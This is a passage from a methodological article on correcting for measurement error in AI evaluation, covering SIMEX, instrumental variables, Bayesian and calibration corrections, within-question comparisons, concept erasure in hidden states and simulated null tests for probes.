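The noise in $Z_1$ is unrelated to both $Z_2$ and the probe score, so the predicted values don't contain it. Noise in $Z_2$ makes the prediction less precise but doesn't bias the second step in a large sample. In the earlier example where a perfectly measured probe got a false coefficient of 0.51, this procedure would make the coefficient approach zero as the number of questions grew. If the probe score is also noisy, the evaluator needs a second, independent probe score as an instrument for the first.

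Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, developed techniques of this kind for economics experiments. They applied them to repeated surveys of Caltech students, whose pay depended on their answers. They replicated three classic experiments and found that the results changed substantially once they accounted for measurement error. They warn that imperfect controls may be leading researchers across the field to identify "new" phenomena.

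However, two runs can share errors, such as an effect of the prompt's wording, and the method then treats the shared error as part of the true score. The method also works poorly when the second run adds little information beyond the probe score. In the example with the false coefficient of 0.51, the probe score accounts for 81% of the variance in easiness, so the first step has to rely on the remaining 19%.

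Instrumental-variables estimates are also biased in finite samples, though the bias disappears as the sample grows. For this reason, Dong and Millimet (2023), in *Embrace the Noise*, compare them with ordinary least squares and argue that it is sometimes acceptable to ignore measurement error in a covariate. This is reasonable when confounding is weak or the control is very reliable, but evaluators have to show that one of these conditions holds.

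### Adding noise to find out what noise does

Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, adds noise to the control and uses the resulting changes in an estimate to work out roughly what it would be with no noise. The statisticians John Cook and Leonard Stefanski proposed it in 1994. The evaluator needs to know the variance of the error in the control. In one version, described in *Addressing Confounding and Continuous Exposure Measurement Error Using Corrected Score Functions* (2024), the analyst adds noise with 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times that variance, repeats the analysis 100 times at each level and averages the results. The analyst then fits a quadratic curve to the averages and extends it back to −1 times the variance, where the added noise would cancel the original noise.

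SIMEX is attractive because it requires no formula for the bias. An evaluator could apply it to a long pipeline that residualizes signals, trains a probe and calculates the added AUROC by rerunning the pipeline on noisier inputs.

But, as *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) emphasizes, SIMEX works only if the fitted curve has the right shape. In the example with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the probe's coefficient should be zero, but ordinary regression gives 0.29. If we add noise to token confidence at the four levels above, the coefficient rises to 0.34, 0.37, 0.39 and 0.40. A quadratic curve fits these five values closely, but extrapolating it to −1 gives 0.17. The true curve falls steeply between 0 and −1, where the evaluator has no data, so SIMEX removes only about 40% of the false contribution.

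Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise. If token confidence were averaged over one, two or four runs, the coefficient would be 0.29, 0.20 or 0.13, respectively. Extending a quadratic through those three points to zero noise gives 0.03, which is close to the true value. This works only for noise that changes between runs.

Little guidance also exists on using SIMEX when several variables contain error. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* discusses a study of weight gain in pregnancy with a noisy outcome and up to 18 noisy covariates. No SIMEX software was readily available for that study.

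### Bayesian models need correlated constructs

A Bayesian model can treat each question's true familiarity and easiness as unknowns and estimate them along with the regression coefficients. Gelman recommends this approach in a blog post on Westfall and Yarkoni's paper, where he writes that one can put the measurement-error model "directly into the posterior distribution". The evaluator specifies how each signal arises from its true value, and can express uncertainty about a signal's reliability as a probability distribution instead of picking one number.

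The measurement-error model must also allow the constructs to correlate. Suppose the evaluator gives familiarity and easiness separate, independent prior distributions. The model then estimates each question's easiness from token confidence alone, by shrinking that confidence towards the average. Shrinking every value by the same proportion rescales the control without changing what it controls for. In the example with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the coefficient for familiarity in a large sample would be 0.32, which is further from the correct value of zero than the uncorrected 0.29. If the model also estimates the correlation between the constructs, it can use the probe score to help estimate easiness, and the coefficient goes to zero.

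Yarkoni replied to Gelman that researchers can model measurement error, in a Bayesian framework or otherwise, but that incremental validity is surprisingly hard to establish once they do. Gelman agreed that users still have to include the error in the model, and noted that most people don't bother because such models remain a special topic.

### Corrections for machine learning

Evaluators often want to control for hundreds of observed features, such as the words in a prompt, as well as a construct like difficulty. Double machine learning handles the observed features by training one model to predict the outcome from them and another to predict the focal signal. It then relates the two sets of prediction errors. This is residualizing with flexible models instead of linear regressions. Each prediction comes from a model that didn't train on that question, which limits overfitting.

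This doesn't correct for noise in a control. Song and Hong (2026), in *Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates*, consider analyses where the researcher combines several indicators of a construct into a score and controls for it. The error in the score doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Song and Hong estimate the covariance of this error from a model of the indicators and subtract it before calculating the final coefficients, much like replacing 1 with 0.8 and 0.6 above. Across 12 simulated conditions, the correction reduced the bias by 66% to 95%.

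Part of the remaining bias arose because the machine-learning model that predicts the score also fits some of the score's noise. When Song and Hong made a second adjustment for this and used the same type of learner and settings for all three predictions, the bias was within 0.004 of what they got using the true values. They also prove that small errors in the machine-learning predictions have almost no effect on the estimate, while errors in the noise covariance affect it directly. More sophisticated learners therefore don't reduce the evaluator's dependence on the measurement model.

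### Calibrating against true values

Sometimes researchers can check a noisy signal against the truth for part of the data. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (Sondhi, 2026) addresses medical studies that use AI to extract patients' characteristics from clinical notes. A company typically builds the extraction system and checks it against human-coded records, but researchers receive only the extracted data and some accuracy figures. They use Cox regression to relate the characteristics to how soon an event such as death occurs.

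Sondhi proposes that the company regress each true characteristic on all the extracted ones and publish the slopes as a matrix. Researchers can then correct the coefficients from any standard software by multiplying them by the inverse of the transposed matrix. With a single characteristic, this means dividing by the slope. If true age rises by 0.8 years for each extra year of extracted age, the researcher divides the age coefficient by 0.8. With several characteristics, the matrix also accounts for errors they share, because the company has compared the extracted values with the truth. This is a major advantage over corrections that use only reliabilities. The usual accuracy figures can't replace the matrix, since two systems with identical precision and recall can bias the coefficients differently.

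The correction assumes that extraction errors don't depend on the outcome once we know the true characteristics, and that the relationship between true and extracted values is linear. The linearity assumption is only an approximation for yes-or-no characteristics, and even when it holds, the method is approximate for Cox regression. In simulations, the correction still worked well when the relationship was mildly nonlinear.

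Evaluators of AI models can use this method when they can check the control against a true value, as they can when a language model labels each question's topic. Difficulty has no human-coded record to check against. Evaluators could use a more thorough measurement as the standard, such as the success rate from hundreds of attempts on a subset of questions, but the correction would then miss whatever that measurement misses.

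### Judges that share a bias

Language models that judge other models' answers tend to make similar mistakes, such as rewarding length. Suppose quality accounts for 50% of the variance in each judge's scores, a shared preference for long answers for 20%, and the judge's own noise for 30%. Averaging five judges reduces the noise but not the shared preference. The reliability estimated from the judges' agreement would be 0.92, but quality would account for only 66% of the variance in the average. With unlimited judges, that share would rise only to 71%. A structural equation model with a single construct would have the same problem, because it treats all the variance the judges share as quality.

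*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) adds further constructs to represent the biases that judges share. It separates direct dependencies between particular judges from factors that affect many of them, then identifies one factor as quality and weights the judges accordingly. On 12 public benchmarks, this improved on existing ways of combining judges, reducing error by up to 26.8%.

The scores alone can't show which factor is quality. For continuous scores, Zhao and colleagues choose the factor behind the most shared variation, assuming that judges agree about quality more than about anything else. If length affected every judge's scores more than quality did, this rule would select length. They suggest checking against a small set of human ratings when the assumption is doubtful, which seems wise in any important evaluation. Their proof that the factors can be recovered from continuous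 scores also requires the factors to be independent, but quality and length may well correlate, since useful detail takes space.

### A robustness check that adds noise

*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) includes a check for measurement error in a study with few units. Three copies of a model answer a multiple-choice question and then debate it for three rounds. A "collapse" is a debate in which the majority starts out right and ends up wrong. The researchers wanted to use a simple test to predict which models collapse most often. They challenge a model's answer with eight counterarguments and record how often the model changes its answer.

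Across 14 models, this flip rate had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the collapse rate. To allow for measurement error, Li, Liu and Yuen repeatedly shifted each model's flip rate by a random amount based on its standard error, drew a plausible collapse rate for each model and recalculated the correlation. The median correlation was 0.73 (95% interval 0.55 to 0.85) for the original nine models and 0.84 (0.78 to 0.89) for the 14 models. They conclude that the association "survives explicit measurement-error correction".

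This procedure shows that the association isn't fragile, but it doesn't correct for measurement error. It adds noise to estimates that are already noisy, like SIMEX without the extrapolation step. That is why the median of 0.84 is below the original 0.86, whereas a correction for independent noise would normally raise a simple correlation.

It also tests only the simple association, where noise is mostly harmless. The more worrying possibility is that less capable models both change their answers more and collapse more. Initial accuracy predicted collapse nearly as well as the flip rate did. When Li, Liu and Yuen averaged the models within seven developer families, collapse had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the flip rate and −0.82 with initial accuracy. Controlling for initial accuracy left a partial correlation of 0.77 between the flip rate and collapse (p = 0.088). They rightly don't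 claim that the flip rate predicts collapse independently of capability.

These figures imply a rank correlation of about −0.71 between the flip rate and initial accuracy, so the break-even formula gives a value of $0.71 \times 0.82 / 0.89$, or about 0.66. If initial accuracy captures less than about two thirds of the variance in the relevant capability, the flip rate's positive contribution disappears. This estimate is rough, because the formula is meant for ordinary correlations and there are only seven families. But it addresses the noise in the control, which the random shifts don't.

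A separate problem mattered more than random noise. For four of the 14 models, all Qwen models in reasoning mode, most responses stopped before stating a final answer, so the software had to guess it. When Li, Liu and Yuen reran those four with reasoning turned off, the correlation across the 14 models fell from 0.86 to 0.62, well below the interval of 0.78 to 0.89 from the measurement-error check. The correlation across families rose slightly, to 0.93. The check allowed for random error in each model's figures, but not for a fault that affected four related models in the same way.

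## Which study designs avoid the need for a noisy control?

Some study designs break the correlation between a signal and question difficulty, or compare only equally difficult cases, so evaluators don't have to measure difficulty.

### Random assignment

In the earlier example with familiarity and easiness, the probe's false coefficient was $\beta_2\pi(1-\lambda)$, where $\beta_2$ is the influence of easiness on success, $\pi$ is the slope for predicting easiness from familiarity, and $\lambda$ is the share of the confounding that the control removes. Random assignment makes $\pi$ zero, because a coin toss has no relation to easiness, so the false coefficient disappears even if the control is pure noise. The false-positive rate, averaged over all of Brunner and Austin's simulated conditions, was 5.0% when the constructs were uncorrelated and 63% when they correlated at 0.9. Chance imbalances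 remain in any one experiment, but the usual standard errors account for them, and they shrink with more data.

An evaluator can randomly assign the content of a prompt, the sampling temperature or the number of tokens a model may use for reasoning, but not a probe score. In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) asked four models for facts such as a place's population, after showing them examples with answers about other places. The models' answers shifted towards the average of the numbers in the examples. The shift grew with the number of examples and was larger in the smaller models. Because the researchers chose the examples, an error in the control (the correct answer) could not have created this effect, as long as their choice didn't depend on the target question.

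In an observational analysis from the same paper, a probe trained to read when people started their careers also predicted their birth years, even after controlling for the actual career starts. Nobody can assign birth years at random, so this result depends on how well the recorded career starts match what the model has learned.

Randomization prevents confounding only in the comparison between the assigned conditions. Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns reasoning lengths, then controls for token confidence measured after the reasoning. The assigned length may have changed token confidence, so this control can remove part of the effect or introduce a new bias. Imperfect compliance is less harmful, because if some models don't reason for the assigned length, comparing the groups as assigned usually understates a real effect but doesn't create a false one.

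### Comparing answers to the same question

When random assignment is impossible, evaluators can often hold the question fixed. Suppose the probe score for answer $j$ to question $i$ is

$$X_{ij} = D_i + S_{ij},$$

where $D_i$ includes everything about the question that affects all its answers equally, and $S_{ij}$ is specific to the answer. The difference between two answers' scores is $S_{i1} - S_{i2}$. Difficulty cancels exactly, with no slope to estimate and no difficulty measure to get wrong. This is why the comparison of right and wrong answers to the same question was Kirin's best evidence that a probe measured something besides difficulty.

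The two answers can still differ in length, style or how early they state a conclusion, and any of these differences could explain the probe's success. The design also uses only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Kirin obtained 93 such questions from 2,000 grade-school mathematics problems. The results therefore describe questions of intermediate difficulty and may not hold for questions that the model nearly always gets right.

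Those 93 questions produced 253 pairs, but pairs from the same question are not independent, so Kirin calculated intervals by resampling questions instead of pairs. The order of the answers can also cause errors. In earlier work, Kirin trained a scorer on pairs in random order but tested it with the better answer always first, and the scorer had learned to favour the first position. The corrected scorer uses only the difference between the two answers' hidden states, so swapping the answers reverses the sign of its score.

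The same logic applies to any grouping that researchers know exactly. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) studied steering, which means adding a direction to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. They measured how cleanly examples with and without the desired behaviour separate in the hidden states. This separation correlated at 0.76 with how well steering worked, and at 0.74 after they controlled for the dataset. A dataset's identity has no measurement error, so the control removes every constant difference between datasets, but it can't remove differences between layers or models within a dataset. Bhattarai and Alhanai describe their evidence as correlational.

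### Changing one feature at a time

Evaluators can also create the pairs themselves. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) interrupted models at many points in their reasoning and asked for an answer using two different wordings. Both wordings followed the same reasoning, so difficulty and progress were the same within each pair. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time, compared with 16% in the final third. Across 46,360 pairs, the two wordings were almost equally accurate, so the disagreement wasn't due to one bad wording. An early answer seems to depend heavily on how the evaluator asks for it. If the models sample their answers at random, some of the disagreement could be sampling noise, which the evaluator could measure by using the same wording twice.

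An edit is only useful if it leaves everything else that matters unchanged. In the coding audit described earlier, Weon and Kang could verify this by rerunning each program's tests after adding comments. It is harder to verify when the edit changes something like a review's sentiment. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to rewrite texts and found that it nearly always corrected typos too, whatever it was asked to change.

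Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points for positive sentiment and subtracts 0.3 for typos, and all the original texts contain typos that the rewrites remove. Comparing positive originals with their negative rewrites gives an estimated sentiment effect of $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$, while comparing negative originals with their positive rewrites gives $0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5$. If 80% of the originals are positive, the average estimate is 0.02, a tenth of the true effect.

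Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting each text twice, first to change the sentiment and then to change it back. They compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Neither rewrite has typos, so the difference in the example is 0.2 in both directions. They prove that the method gives the right average effect if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the reward without altering the effect of sentiment. It would fail if, for example, the rewriter made texts longer only when making them positive.

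Rewriting twice also lets evaluators check the edits. If the first rewrite changed only the sentiment, reversing it would restore the original rewards. In one test on a set of dialogues, the rewards after the second rewrite clearly differed from the originals, so the rewriter must have changed something else. Evaluators who read the rewrites can confirm that the sentiment changed, but they are less likely to notice other changes.

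### Erasing information from hidden states

A probe can show that a model's hidden states contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether it does by removing the information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. Erasing coarse parts of speech, such as noun or verb, reduced BERT's accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions only reduced it to 90%. Probes could also detect where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. But erasing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy, so BERT apparently didn't need it to predict words.

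This kind of erasure is residualizing applied to hidden states. Suppose the label $z$ is 1 for nouns and 0 for other words, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average hidden states of the two groups. Regressing the hidden state $h$ on the label and keeping the residual, without changing the overall average, gives

$$h' = h - (m_1 - m_0)(z - \bar z).$$

Both groups now have the same average. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this is the smallest change that leaves hidden states uncorrelated with the label. It also gives a version that learns from labelled examples which direction to remove, then applies the same projection to any hidden state, so new words don't need labels. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that ablating a direction, by subtracting a hidden state's component along it, is the special case of LEACE in which the hidden states' dimensions are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1.

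Noisy labels harm the subtraction version much more than the projection version. Suppose half the words are nouns and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. The labels then correlate with the truth at 0.8, so subtracting the part they predict leaves $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$ of the hidden states' covariance with being a noun. A noisy token-confidence control causes the same error. In the projection version, random mistakes shrink the measured difference between the groups' averages but don't change its direction, so with enough data the projection removes the same direction as it would with perfect labels.

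Systematic labeling errors are a problem for both versions. *LEACE* used software to label parts of speech in large text collections. If such software tends to mislabel words in certain contexts, and the hidden states represent those contexts, the estimated direction will be wrong. The projection will then leave some part-of-speech information in place and remove some information about context.

### What linear erasure guarantees

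After LEACE, no linear classifier can predict the erased label from the hidden states better than a constant guess, but this is guaranteed only on the data used to fit the erasure. A fully fitted linear probe must score an AUROC of 0.5 on those data. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this score is therefore no evidence about new data.

The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers either, and a language model's later layers are nonlinear. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that even the predictions of a simple classifier with several classes can reveal an erased concept. Stronger methods also remove nonlinear traces, but *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) finds that doing so loses more of the useful information. A model whose behaviour doesn't change after linear erasure may still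 be using the concept in a nonlinear form.

Erasing a signal overall can also leave it detectable within subgroups. For example, He and colleagues used LEACE to remove signs of a chest tube from representations of chest X-rays while preserving signs of a collapsed lung. Chest tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They prove that when tubes and collapsed lungs are associated, no method can remove linear information about tubes both overall and within each diagnosis while preserving linear information about the diagnosis. If patients with and without a tube have the same average representation within each diagnosis, but collapsed lungs are more common in one group, the groups' overall averages can match only if patients with and without a collapsed lung also have the same average. The representation would then contain no linear information about the diagnosis.

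Erasing difficulty from hidden states before training a probe for success has the same problem. Either a linear probe can still partly predict difficulty among questions with the same outcome, or a linear probe can no longer predict success.

### Side effects and unnatural hidden states

Erasure can damage a model in ways unrelated to the concept. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment with several erasure methods. The original method, which repeatedly trains a classifier and removes the directions it uses, reduced accuracy from 94% to 9% when they erased words' grammatical roles. But removing an equal number of random directions reduced it to 5%. The method had applied 779 projections to vectors with only 768 dimensions, so little of the vectors remained in either case.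 LEACE removed just 41 directions and reduced accuracy to 87%, compared with 94% for random directions. This is still evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles, but the effect is about 7 percentage points rather than the 85-point drop seen with the original method.

Erasing random directions controls for the amount of damage, but not for the loss of correlated information. A word's grammatical role correlates with its position in the sentence, for example, so erasing one removes some of the other. Elazar and colleagues therefore gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its later layers. If accuracy doesn't recover, the erasure removed something else that mattered. Recovery is weaker evidence that nothing else was lost, because retraining may have compensated for other losses.

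Adding a direction has side effects too. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, studied steering with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break hidden states down into many simpler components. Adding a single feature could shift a model's output differently depending on the context and also change unrelated features.

A more fundamental objection is that the altered hidden states may never occur naturally. Suppose a model's natural states all lie inside a circle of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from the state $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$, we get $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common methods of intervention produce such unnatural states. These are harmless if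 the unnatural part has no effect on later layers. But they can activate a pathway that the model never normally uses, and so produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so any intervention that relied on them was using the wrong mechanism. They then used a method that searches the hidden states for directions whose replacement changes the model's answer as intended. In a test of whether the model chose "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of this method's successes came mainly from the added pathways, except when the pathways kept every unit within its natural range. The altered states in these false successes tended to be closer to the nearest natural states than those in genuine successes, so measuring that distance didn't help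 to identify the false ones.

This doesn't mean that most published interventions are wrong. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual units being active outside their normal range. But about 30% of successes on a grammar task relied on this in Qwen2.5-7B, under one restricted form of the search. Liu and Chen's check can also miss pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual. An intervention gives good evidence that a hidden state can affect behaviour, but weaker evidence about how the model normally produces that behaviour.

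### Placebo signals and simulated nulls

When evaluators have only observational data, they can find out what result the analysis would give if the claim were false, and compare the real result with that instead of with zero. They can do this by removing random directions or by shuffling the labels before training a probe. In one of Kirin's experiments, probes trained on shuffled labels picked a best answer 33% to 42% of the time, although chance was 28%. The reason is unknown, but comparing the real probes with chance would have exaggerated their success. Evaluators should repeat the shuffling many times, because a single shuffled fit doesn't show how much such scores vary.

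Shuffling labels can reveal a faulty procedure but not confounding, because it also breaks the link between the probe and difficulty. A placebo signal used to test for confounding should be as strongly related to difficulty as the real signal but lack the claimed information. Kim and Moon's placebo, which used other models' forecasts, came close to this.

If no such placebo exists, evaluators can simulate one. Here is the procedure for a probe and token confidence:

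1. Fix the analysis and the result to report, such as the partial correlation or the added AUROC.
2. Estimate the reliabilities of the probe score ($a$) and token confidence ($c$) from repeated measurements.
3. Draw a random easiness $T$ for each question, with mean 0 and variance 1. Generate the signals as $X = \sqrt{a}\,T + \sqrt{1-a}\,e_X$ and $Z = \sqrt{c}\,T + \sqrt{1-c}\,e_Z$, where $e_X$ and $e_Z$ are random noise with variance 1. If repeated runs show that the signals share errors, give the noise the same correlation.
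4. Generate success from $T$ and fresh noise, choosing the strength of the relationship so that $Z$ predicts success as well as it does in the real data.
5. Run the whole planned analysis on the simulated data, including any splits into training and test questions.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 at least 1,000 times, and count how often the simulated result is as large as the real one.
7. Repeat everything with lower values of $c$, since reruns usually overestimate it.

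If the simulated signals correlate with each other more strongly than the real ones do, the probe probably contains lasting influences besides easiness. The evaluator can then reduce the probe's dependence on $T$ until the correlations match, and replace the variation this removes with variation unrelated to success.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 questions, the probe's reliability is 0.8, token confidence's reliability $c$ is 0.6, token confidence correlates at 0.54 with success, and the real partial correlation for the probe is 0.45. That partial correlation would be highly significant in an ordinary test. But 95% of the simulated values would lie between about 0.36 and 0.46, so a single construct could easily produce the real result. If $c$ were 0.7, that range would be about 0.25 to 0.37, and the same 0.45 would be good evidence against a single construct. If $c$ were 0.5, the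 simulated values would centre on 0.53. The evaluator should therefore reject the one-construct explanation only if the real result exceeds the simulated ones even at the lowest plausible value of $c$. Even then, the evaluator doesn't know what else the probe measures.

### Claiming only better prediction

Evaluators who can't use any of these designs can limit themselves to claiming that the signal improves prediction. They should report how much it improves held-out predictions over the strongest baseline a user would have. That baseline should include a simple text classifier or an average of several runs, if available. In Kirin, for example, adding hidden states to a baseline of question features and a simple classifier that read the model's visible text raised the AUROC by only 0.014, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.050.

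Duan makes a claim of this kind in a study of steering. Duan predicted each feature's side effects from measurements taken before steering, and compared the predictions with simple baselines, such as how often the feature is active. Duan then used the predictions to choose among features not used to fit the predictor, and tested the chosen features on new text. In GPT-2, these features had more consistent effects and disturbed other features less. The benefit was partial in the other three models. The best predictors also differed between models, so Duan recommends the screening method but doesn't claim to have found a general cause of side effects.

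The following table gives the weakest design that can support each kind of claim.

| Claim | Weakest design that can support it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The signal improves prediction for someone who has the baseline | Held-out comparison with the strongest available baseline | Why it helps |
| Two signals measure more than one construct | Simulated null over a range of plausible reliabilities | What the additional construct is |
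| The signal reflects something besides the question's difficulty | Comparison of answers to the same question | Length, style and timing of the answers |
| A feature of a text changes a model's score or behaviour | Edited pairs, with checks for unintended changes | Whether the effect is the same in other texts |
| A model's behaviour depends on information in its hidden states | Erasure, compared with removing random directions and restoring the labels | Correlated information and nonlinear traces |
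| A direction in the hidden states can produce a behaviour | Steering or replacement, compared with random directions | Whether the model normally uses that direction |
| The model normally produces the behaviour in this way | Intervention, with checks that later layers stay within their natural patterns of activity | Unusual pathways that the checks can't detect |
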